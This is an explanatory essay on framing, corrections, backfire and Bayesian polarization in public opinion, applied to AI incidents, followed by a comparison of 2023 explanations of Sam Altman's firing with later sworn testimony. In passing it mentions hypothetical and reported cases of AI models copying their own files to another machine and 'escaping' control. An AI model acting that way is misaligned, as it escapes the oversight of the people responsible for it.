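The overall average hardly moved because the groups moved in opposite directions. According to the theory, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians should disagree most. Egalitarian communitarians were 0.08 points more favourable than hierarchical individualists without the information, but 0.24 points less favourable with it, a swing of 0.32 points, or about a tenth of the scale's range.

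The experiment became well known after *Nature Nanotechnology* published it as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), but its result is modest. If the 350 informed people split evenly among the four types, each type had fewer than 90. The significance tests were one-tailed, which makes it easier to confirm a difference in the predicted direction. Hierarchical communitarians moved towards risk as far as egalitarian ones did, so the divergence seems to follow individualism more than hierarchy. Republicans and Democrats diverged by only 0.12, which Braman and colleagues do not report as significant.

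The experiment also didn't test group loyalty, because participants didn't learn what people like themselves thought. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a follow-up that came closer to doing so. The researchers attributed arguments about nanotechnology to fictional policy experts, and participants tended to side with whichever expert seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. When both sides included experts who seemed to share participants' values, the cultural groups' views moved closer together. If people respond to AI incidents the same way, a safety researcher who calls an alarming story overstated should persuade more of the safety camp than a sceptic who makes the same point.

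In another follow-up, researchers looked for a description of nanotechnology that would appeal to everyone. They described companies making money from nanotechnology that cleans up the environment, which should have appealed both to people who value markets and to people who value nature, but the groups stayed divided. Messages about using nanotechnology against biological weapons or arsenic in groundwater made people think nanotechnology was riskier, apparently because their anxiety about those threats carried over to the technology.

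Kahan's group warned that nanotechnology could become as politically divisive as nuclear power. It never did, so a split that appears in a survey after people read two paragraphs may not develop in public life. Experiments on subjects that people already argue about have also failed to reproduce the pattern. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, gave people evidence about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. Supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence and stayed about as far apart as before.

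### AI narratives and party cues

The largest of the recent experiments on AI had a similar result to Guess and Coppock's. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read nothing, while others read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician about the economic effects of automation and AI. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

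The statements mostly weakened people's existing views. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic, while the pessimistic and balanced ones raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference by political ideology, knowledge of AI or country, but the statements did increase polarization among some groups, including the over-65s and people with negative feelings towards technology. Members of the rival camps presumably have stronger feelings about AI than the public does, so the average result may not apply to them.

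What people said in this survey was also a poor guide to what they did. Nearly 43% said they would sign a petition on the subject, and about 3% signed one. (The link to the petition came only at the end of the survey, which probably lost some signatures.)

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that framing can change people's views on AI policy even when it concerns a side issue. They showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

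Neither experiment tested party loyalty directly. Political scientists usually test it with party cues, which are statements of which party supports which policy. These cues have more influence when people can't tell which position their side holds. LSE (2019) described an experiment in which cues had more effect on opinions about preschool policy than about unemployment benefits, where the liberal and conservative positions are more obvious.

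AI regulation has looked more like preschool policy. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Donald Trump, far more cross-party agreement than on other issues. That may be changing. In May, The Washington Times (2026) reported an Axios Harris poll in which Republicans viewed AI companies much more favourably than Democrats did, although the parties' views had been roughly equal in 2024.

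Other surveys find that opinions about AI line up with politics. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports a study of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians whose beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to match their party preferences. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than others to favour moderating what AI systems produce. The paper suggests that voters take their lead from politicians, but a survey can't rule out that voters and politicians in the same party agree because they share the same values. An experiment could test whether voters follow politicians by randomly varying which party people are told has backed a rule.

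Such experiments on other subjects have given mixed results, and the amount of other information people have seems to matter. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested whether people rely less on their party when they are encouraged to think harder or given clear information about the policy. Only the information had a measurable effect, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026). Rasmus Skytte tested party cues as they appear in real news coverage, which usually contains more information about the policy than an artificial vignette does. Most people barely changed their views, according to *Real News, Weak Party Cues*. By the same reasoning, a camp leader's interpretation of an AI incident should have most influence in the first hours, when followers have little other information.

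### How long a first framing lasts

Most framing experiments measure people's opinions once, shortly after they read a message. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, instead spread opposing messages over time. One of their two experiments concerned the Patriot Act, an American surveillance law, and the other a proposal to manage urban growth. Opposing arguments cancelled out when people received them together. When the arguments came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who evaluated each message carefully as they received it had more stable opinions, and the earlier message kept more of its influence on them.

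This result counts against the idea that whoever speaks first wins, but these participants could not choose what to read. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) ran a similar experiment on health care policy and let some people choose their own information, and the result reversed. People who could choose kept the opinion they had formed from the first frame and rejected later ones, much as participants did when the researchers repeated the first frame several times.

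A little algebra reconciles the two findings. Suppose an early frame moves opinion by an amount e, and an equally strong opposing frame arrives later. If a share d of the early effect survives until then, and the person gives the later frame a weight w between 0 and 1, the net effect is

e × (d − w)

When people see both frames together and take both seriously, d and w are both 1 and the effects cancel. In Chong and Druckman's delayed conditions, d had shrunk, so the later frame had the larger effect. People who choose their own reading keep returning to the early frame, which keeps d high, and they discount the later one, which lowers w. The first framing then lasts because they keep reading more of it, not because coming first gives it any special power. Someone who follows an AI incident through one camp's accounts is in much the same position.

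Battiston and colleagues tested whether statements about AI have a lasting effect. In their main survey, pessimistic and optimistic statements produced a 9.3-point gap in their readers' demand for intervention. About two months later, they questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference between those who had read different statements. With roughly 750 people in each group, the second survey would almost certainly have detected a gap as large as the original, but it could easily have missed one of 3 points. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump was elected and the German government fell, so participants also had other political news to think about.

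A first framing might also crowd out other concerns. The present-harms camp makes this claim about talk of extinction, in what is known as the Distraction Argument. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which worried participants more than catastrophe did in every condition.

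According to the University of Zurich, Hoes cautiously concludes that talking about distant dangers need not make people less alert to current ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further. It objects to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" but treats the finding as more credible coming from someone with that attitude, and it advises readers to assume that claims that one worry distracts from the other are generally false. The experiments don't fully support that advice, because they asked about each worry separately, and a person could rate both as serious without having to choose between them. Asking people to divide a fixed sum of money between the two would be a harder test.

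People can worry about several risks at once, but when they explain a single incident, blaming one cause more can mean blaming another less. A reader equally concerned about rogue machines and negligent companies may blame negligence less for a particular break-in the more it looks like the work of an uncontrollable model.

### Corrections and the missing cause

The continued influence effect can occur even in people who accept that a claim was withdrawn. The psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert studied it in *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992) and published their best-known experiments in 1994. Their work provided the standard demonstration, in which participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire.

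1. An early message said that a closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders.
2. A later message corrected this: the closet had been empty.
3. Participants then answered questions about the fire, such as what could have caused the explosions, and about what they remembered, including the correction.

Many people who remembered the correction still blamed the explosions on the paint and gas. It made little difference whether the correction came right after the claim or later in the story. This counted against the explanation that people had built too many inferences on the claim to undo them all.

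Johnson and Seifert suspected that people kept relying on the claim because it explained something. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* they set out to compare information that supplies a cause with information that is merely mentioned. In the 1994 experiments, discredited information kept its influence when it supplied a cause, but a passing mention of the same materials had little effect. Participants referred to the paint and gas far less when they received evidence of arson than when they received only the correction. The correction alone left the explosions unexplained, so people went back to the only cause they had, while the evidence of arson gave them another.

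The same logic applies to a company that wants to correct a story about its model. Suppose logs show that a model copied its own files to another machine. "It was not trying to escape" leaves the copying unexplained, whereas "a test script instructed it to make a backup" explains it. But in the first hours nobody may know the real cause, so the earliest corrections are often bare denials, which are weaker than corrections that explain what happened.

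Some continued influence is also reasonable, because corrections can be wrong. If a reader is 80% sure of a claim and thinks a retraction is nine times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, a retraction should lower the reader's odds on the claim from 4:1 to 4:9, which is still a probability of about 31%. The participants' answers in the warehouse study don't show how much of the effect was doubt of this kind and how much was a failure of memory or reasoning.

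Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, show that corrections usually fail to remove all of a false claim's influence, but they differ on how much remains. In *Debunking* (2017), Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants. People who had read a false claim and its correction still differed from people who had never read the claim by between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. At the lower figure, the average corrected reader leaned towards the claim more strongly than about 77% of people who had never read it. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of only −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. At that size, the average corrected reader leaned towards the claim more strongly than about 54% of people who had never read it.

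Part of the gap must come from which studies were chosen and what they measured, so neither number can be applied directly to AI. The conditions that weakened corrections are more useful. Chan and colleagues found that false beliefs persisted more when people had thought up reasons to support them, as members of a camp are likely to do in the hours after an incident. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when they were delayed, when the false claim had been repeated, and when it had come from a credible source. Corrections worked better when they fitted the audience's worldview or came from whoever had made the original claim.

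Distrust of the corrector also matters when the corrector is an AI system. In an experiment with 2,144 participants, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions when they had been warned that it was politically biased. People increasingly ask chatbots about the news, so a camp could weaken a chatbot's correction by accusing the chatbot of bias beforehand.

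### The dispute over backfire

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that a correction can "backfire", strengthening the belief it was meant to remove. They gave students a mock news story in which President George W. Bush's words suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction, and some students also read a correction. Conservatives who read the correction became more convinced that the weapons had existed. The finding was widely cited as a reason to be careful about correcting people at all.

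The experiment had only 130 participants. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) tested for the backfire effect in a much larger project, which eventually covered 52 issues and more than 10,100 people. They found no correction that reliably produced it. Flynn and Li, in a summary of the same title for public relations professionals, note that this held even when the false claim came from a politician of the participant's own party. They suggest that most people avoid the mental effort of arguing against a correction.

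Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016) that participants were especially happy to accept corrections that contradicted the other side. People may therefore accept some corrections more readily than others while still moving at least a little in the right direction.

Some apparent backfire comes from poor measurement. People will answer a confusing question differently on two occasions even without a correction in between, and some will seem more convinced the second time. Swire-Thompson (2022) checked for this by re-questioning both people who had received a correction and people who had not. None of the 21 misconceptions backfired more in the corrected group, and the ones that seemed to backfire most were those people rated least consistently. Backfire could still occur in an untested setting, such as when a committed camp responds to a company it despises, but there is little reason to withhold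 a correction for fear of it.

The two sides of the dispute later worked together on *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, in which Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood corrected Donald Trump's 2016 claims about rising crime. His supporters' beliefs about crime became more accurate, but they liked him just as much as before. A correction after an AI incident might similarly change what people believe about the log files without changing their opinion of the company or of AI.

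### Two readers and one admission

When two camps move apart after reading the same document, this doesn't prove that either is biased, though each is inclined to take it as proof of the other's bias. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why. It multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

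Suppose a company admits that its model did something nobody intended. The loss-of-control reading is that the event shows a powerful system escaping human control. Anna thinks this reading is 70% likely to be true, and that the admission is three times as likely if it is true as if it is false. Ben thinks the reading is 30% likely to be true, and that the admission is only a third as likely if it is true as if it is false.

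- Anna: (0.7 / 0.3) × 3 = 7, which is a probability of 7/8, or 87.5%.
- Ben: (0.3 / 0.7) × 1/3 = 1/7, which is a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%.

They began 40 points apart, moved in opposite directions, and ended 75 points apart, which meets the definition of polarization in *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024). Yet both applied the rule correctly, and the calculation did not include what either of them wanted to be true.

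Anna and Ben diverge because they disagree about what an admission means. Their different starting points alone would not have driven them apart. If Ben had shared Anna's ratio of 3, the admission would have raised him from 30% to about 56% and narrowed the gap to 31 points. Both could have reasonable grounds for their views. Anna may think that companies admit such things mainly when events force them to, and so put the chance of an admission at 60% after a real loss of control and 20% otherwise. Ben may think that companies hide real disasters and boast about invented ones, and so put the chances at 10% and 30%. Their disagreement about the machine then depends on a disagreement about corporate behaviour, which the record of past admissions could help to settle.

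This kind of reasoning can just as easily hide a bias. If Ben settled on his likelihoods after seeing which ones would protect his opinion, the arithmetic would look the same. One way to check is to ask him beforehand what he would conclude if the company stayed silent. By his own figures, silence is more likely after a real loss of control (90%) than otherwise (70%), so it should raise his probability from 30% to about 35%. Silence should lower Anna's from 70% to about 54%. Someone who grows more certain whether the company confesses or says nothing has broken Bayes' rule, because if one response raises a probability, the other must lower it. A researcher could collect such answers from members of every camp before the next incident and compare them with what the same people said afterwards.

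*Bayesian Polarization* (2025) identifies another sign of bias, which appears when people consider several questions together, such as whether the model was dangerous and whether the company was honest. Bayesians who see the same public evidence can move apart on each question separately, and stay apart. But suppose Anna grows more confident that both answers are yes and less confident that both are no, while Ben does the reverse. Under Bayes' rule, a pair of answers becomes more probable only if it predicted the evidence better than the reader expected on average. Anna's shift therefore requires that two yeses predicted the evidence better than two noes, and Ben's requires the opposite. If they agree on how well each pair predicts the evidence, at least one of them must be doing something other than applying Bayes' rule. This is a strong condition, because people who argue about an incident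 often disagree about how well each pair predicts the evidence.

*The Fake News Effect* (2020) describes an experiment that avoids the problem. Participants answered a factual question related to politics with a number that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying that the truth was higher, or lower, than their number. The message came from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and they had to judge which. By their own estimates, both messages were equally likely from either source, so the direction of the message should not have affected their trust in it, but they trusted it more when it favoured their party.

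So motivated reasoning is real, at least in American politics, even though divergence alone doesn't prove it. The same experiment suggests that the amount of distortion depends on how precise the evidence is. *The Fake News Effect* concludes that motivated reasoners who receive sufficiently precise information would become less polarized. The nanotechnology results fit either explanation. Individualists may have read the warnings defensively, or they may already have held a considered belief that warnings about industry are usually exaggerated.

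### From vignettes to incidents

Kahan and Rejeski acknowledged that their experiments used specialised conditions far removed from real nanotechnology research, and called for field tests with real experts and real data. Several differences suggest that corrections will work less well after AI incidents than in the laboratory. In the warehouse story, the same narrator supplies both the claim and the correction and has no stake in either, whereas an AI company has a stake when it corrects a story about its own model. Researchers also make sure that participants see the correction. Online, most of the audience may have gone by the time a correction appears, as the delays in Community Notes show.

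Someone who has spent ten years predicting that a model will break out of a test, or that the companies will fake a breakout, also has more to lose from a correction than a survey participant who has just learned of the subject. That person may also know far more and have better reasons for the likelihoods they use. Researchers can learn little from samples of the general public about which of these differences matters more.

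Corrections to AI stories also tend to differ in kind from the message about the closet, which declared a claim false. OpenAI's disclosure that it had lowered its models' guardrails before the Hugging Face intrusion added a company decision as a further cause without refuting the claim that the models "escaped". This is closer to the evidence of arson, so Johnson and Seifert's results suggest it would change people's explanations more than a denial would. But arson made the paint and gas unnecessary as an explanation, while lowered guardrails leave room for the loss-of-control reading, because a model can be both badly guarded and hard to control.

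## The 2023 firing of Sam Altman, compared with later testimony

People involved in an AI incident rarely have to explain their actions under oath, but most of the main participants in Sam Altman's firing did because of a separate dispute. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024 and accused it of betraying its charitable mission. Lawyers for both sides questioned the participants about the firing, so readers can now compare the explanations that spread in November 2023 with sworn accounts.

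### What the public knew each day

On the morning of the firing, OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Helen Toner of Georgetown University, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Sutskever and the independent directors voted Altman out.

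- Friday 17 November: The board announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his seat as chairman and resigned as president. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard the news only moments before the public did.
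- Saturday 18 November: Brad Lightcap, a senior executive, told staff in a memo that soon leaked that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.
- Sunday 19 November: After a weekend of talks about Altman's return, the board told staff that it stood by its decision, because his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. It replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.
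- Monday 20 November: Shear wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting the job, and that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. About 500 of some 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and complained that it had given them no written evidence. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part.
- Tuesday 21 November: The New York Times reported that Altman had tried to push Toner off the board over an academic paper that seemed to criticise OpenAI. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo stayed.
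- Wednesday 22 November: Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a dangerous discovery.

In six days, the board gave one reason for firing Altman, a lack of candour, but no examples. Lightcap and Shear mostly rejected other explanations.

### Four explanations

The story that effective altruists had staged a coup rested at first on the affiliations of two of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, and McCauley sat on the board of a charity at the centre of the movement. Users of X were blaming effective altruists over the first weekend. Marc Andreessen, the accelerationist investor, was among the first prominent people to attack the "doomers", and by Monday Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, had blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism in an opinion piece. Some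 effective altruists also accepted the story. In one of their online discussions, a participant was glad that something other than shareholder value had guided the decision, if the reports were true. Another called the affair a disaster for the movement and wanted the directors to explain themselves or resign.

The safety explanation had somewhat better evidence. On Friday the technology news site The Information reported that the firing followed arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. It had a transcript of a staff meeting at which employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a coup. He disagreed with the word and said the board was doing its duty to ensure that OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason as people do, for the benefit of all humanity. The report showed that some employees suspected a dispute about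 safety, but not that the board had one, since an appeal to the mission could cover almost any complaint about a chief executive. The Economist's article about "doomers" and "boomers" brought the same suspicion to more readers that Sunday.

The commercial explanation also appeared on Friday. The journalist Kara Swisher, citing unnamed sources, described growing tension between Sutskever and Altman over their roles and influence. She said Altman had pushed "too far, too fast" at OpenAI's recent conference for developers, where he announced a store for customised chatbots. The conference had taken place eleven days earlier, which was consistent with her account. This explanation merged with the one about safety, because people who fear advanced AI also object to releasing products quickly. It also appealed to critics of corporate power, who saw a charity losing control of its own business.

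The story about Q*, an OpenAI project, came last. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that several researchers had written to the board before the firing about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Some people at OpenAI thought Q* might be a step towards AGI, although so far it could solve maths problems only at about the level of schoolchildren. The sources described the letter as one item in a longer list of grievances. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge soon quoted a source who said the board had never received one. People who retold the story often left out these caveats and said that OpenAI had fired Altman because it had discovered something terrifying.

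That version suited the safety camp, which had long predicted such a discovery, and also enthusiasts, who liked the idea of a secret breakthrough. A similar explanation had come up earlier in the week, before the Reuters report, when a participant in the effective altruists' discussion wondered whether the firing was connected to Altman's announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI "internally". Someone else pointed out that the announcement was a joke on Reddit. The Reuters report appeared after OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, so it can't have influenced the staff revolt.

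Some people did not commit to an explanation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long summaries of AI news, compiled a list of the known facts from the weekend. One effective altruist noted that the board's statement could signal a move towards greater caution, or towards greater speed if the directors thought the mission required spreading AI widely, and called all such readings nearly wild guesses. Another corrected two of his own claims and then withdrew from the discussion. Judging by later testimony, the best guess came from a participant who thought the board was probably accusing Altman of dishonesty about safety-related commitments. Someone could have made that guess from the board's wording and some knowledge of what the company was supposed to be doing, without inside information.

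### The review and Toner's examples

The first substantial evidence came from the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of the new board hired on 8 December 2023. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The lawyers found that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, and not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. They also found that the directors had hurried, without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

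The summary did not settle whether Altman had misled the directors. WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement "accurately recounted" its reasons, which would be true even if the directors were wrong to believe he had misled them. The firm also found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a post that checks Toner's claims one by one, suggests that "mandate" probably has its legal sense here. If so, the finding leaves open whether a reasonable board could have chosen to fire him.

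OpenAI also never published the full report, and the board that approved the summary had already decided to keep Altman. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes the board's chairman, Bret Taylor, describing "a significant breakdown in trust" to reporters, a phrase that assigns no blame.

Toner gave the first public examples in May 2024. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) reported, she accused Altman of withholding information from the board, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying outright. She made four specific charges:

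- The board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.
- Altman did not tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund with the company's name on it.
- He repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.
- He lied to other directors in an attempt to remove her from the board.

The *Evaluation* makes a fair case that the first two complaints, about ChatGPT's launch and the fund, are weaker than they sound. Altman seems to have accepted that the board received no notice of the launch, but the company considered ChatGPT a minor research preview of a kind of model it had already offered to developers for about eight months. Employees reportedly bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Failing to tell the board was serious only if the directors had made clear that they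 expected to hear about such launches. OpenAI maintains that it put the fund in Altman's name for convenience and that he had no financial interest in it.

The other two charges would be serious if true, but in 2024 they rested on Toner's word and anonymous press accounts. Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection.

### What the witnesses swore to

Sutskever gave his deposition on 1 October 2025, and it became public that November. The released pages, reproduced in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, concern a 52-page memo he wrote before the firing. The independent directors had asked him for it after earlier conversations. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever confirmed that this had been his view and that he had thought firing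 Altman was the right response. He sent the memo in a self-deleting email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had written that Altman lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to several other people named in the memo, and said it had not occurred to him. Asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said he had not, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

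Two accusations are weaker evidence if one only repeats the other. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that Altman was habitually dishonest, and thinks an accusation is three times as likely if that is true as if it is false. Two independent accusations would raise the odds to 9:1, a 90% probability. If the second only repeats the first, the odds stay at 3:1, or 75%. Sutskever's evidence falls between these cases because he also described things he had seen himself. For example, he testified that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run.

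Murati's own testimony to the jury at the Oakland trial in spring 2026 filled part of this gap. She said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she nevertheless wanted him to stay as chief executive, and that in 2023 she had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. This makes her a more credible witness on his honesty than someone who had wanted him gone. Her position is also rather strange, since much of the evidence in the memo had come from her.

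Toner and McCauley gave similar accounts of the board's reasoning in recorded testimony. Toner said there had been no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). McCauley spoke of lies, resistance to oversight and concerns that senior executives had brought to the board. The Daily Journal quotes Toner as saying she was used to the board not being informed about things, which supports her complaint about the launch of ChatGPT but also suggests that the lack of notice did not greatly surprise her.

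Altman told the court that he considered himself an honest and trustworthy businessman. California Insider quotes him as saying of the events of 2023, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He regretted what he called misunderstandings. Even if he did not intend to deceive the directors, they might still have heard inconsistent accounts from him.

Every witness had interests. Altman's job was at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats and had reason to defend their decision to fire him, and Murati now runs a competing company. Sutskever also founded a competitor, but he owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so testimony that damaged the company could have cost him a lot of money. The lawyers' interests also shaped the record. Musk's lawyers used the former insiders' testimony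 to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes, and had little reason to ask what he had done well.

The trial did not settle who was right about the firing. The nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026), which was about OpenAI's move towards profit-making, not whether the board was justified in firing Altman. Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS.

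### Safety as a subject and as a motive

The board's explanation has held up best. Three of the four directors who voted for the firing have now given sworn accounts, and all three described a loss of trust. Many people in 2023 took the board's phrase "not consistently candid" as a hint at something worse, such as embezzlement or a sexual scandal, and waited for it to come out. There is now strong evidence that the directors distrusted Altman, and Murati's testimony is good evidence that they had some grounds, though it doesn't establish every lie they alleged.

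The safety explanation was partly right about the subject of the quarrel. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about GPT-4 Turbo and the deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the board had reviewed the model, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony about her own conversations with Altman. She said he had told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no.

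Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He asked an expert on charity governance to assume this was true, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The expert thought no board should tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was not testifying about whether it had happened.

The explanation was much less accurate about motive. Most people who offered it in 2023 meant that the directors thought OpenAI was building something dangerous, or building it too fast. WilmerHale ruled out both motives, and Shear had said much the same after asking the board. The complaint in the testimony is that directors could not rely on what Altman told people about safety reviews, and a director could make that complaint even about a model everyone believed was harmless.

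The directors' concerns about Altman's honesty are hard to separate completely from their fears about AI. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. Reuters reported that Sutskever told the court Altman's conduct did not help with "any grand goal", and that he counted building AGI safely among such goals. People who expect their company to build AGI have more reason than most to mind if its chief executive misleads them. Fear about AI may therefore have made the directors less tolerant of dishonesty, even if they had no dispute with Altman about any particular danger.

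### The other explanations

The commercial explanation held up about as well as the safety explanation. Two of Toner's four examples concerned a product launch and an investment fund. At the trial Shivon Zilis, a former director, recalled that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without telling the board. (Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.) But these were again complaints about what Altman had disclosed. WilmerHale found that neither finances nor the pace of development had caused the firing, and Shear had said on the Monday that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Swisher's remark about tension over roles and influence was closer to the later testimony than her theory about the developers' conference was.

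The story of an effective-altruist coup misidentifies who led the firing. Sutskever, who was not one of the directors with ties to the movement, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He waited until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He thought the request for his memo most likely came from D'Angelo. Toner and McCauley, who did have ties to the movement, held two of the six votes and could not have fired anyone by themselves.

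Some later evidence supports the coup story. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the firing, the board discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees that has close personal ties to effective altruism. Anthropic would have taken over the leadership, and Toner seemed to him the most supportive of the directors. He also confirmed an accusation in the employees' 2023 letter. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that its destruction would be consistent with the company's mission.

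But both events happened after the vote, so they don't show why the board fired Altman. They may show how little Toner valued the company's survival for its own sake. The merger talks were extremely brief, and Toner disputes Sutskever's account of them.

OpenAI's lawyer pursued the same connections in the deposition. She asked Sutskever about Toner's past work at Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky's ties to that foundation, and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Two years after the firing, the same frame still guided the search for evidence. Sutskever confirmed most of the links, but none of them was relevant to what Altman had or had not told the board.

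The account given by opponents of the coup story deserves the same test. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* that the firing was mainly about lying and management, as he had said at the time, and the testimony supports him. He also calls blaming effective altruism "a brilliant response" that buried Altman's misdeeds and removed his opponents. This implies that somebody planned it, and there is little evidence of that. Investors such as Andreessen and Khosla had their own reasons to dislike the movement and didn't need instructions to blame it. Altman clearly benefited from the story, but that doesn't show he designed it.

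Nothing in the later testimony supports the claim that Q* led to the firing. WilmerHale's finding about safety and the pace of development counts against it, and so does the timing, since Sutskever's complaints about Altman went back at least a year. But the project was real. In 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry, and that September the company released its first "reasoning" model, o1, which grew out of it. The rumor therefore contained an accurate early report about OpenAI's research, which was more important than its apparently mistaken explanation of the firing.

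Sworn testimony can also give rise to rumors. After the deposition became public, one summary on X exaggerated it, claiming that Sutskever had plotted with Murati for over a year to remove Altman. In the transcript, Sutskever objected that "planning" was the wrong word because removing Altman had not seemed feasible before. At the trial, he did confirm that he had discussed it with Murati for a long time.

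### The board's silence

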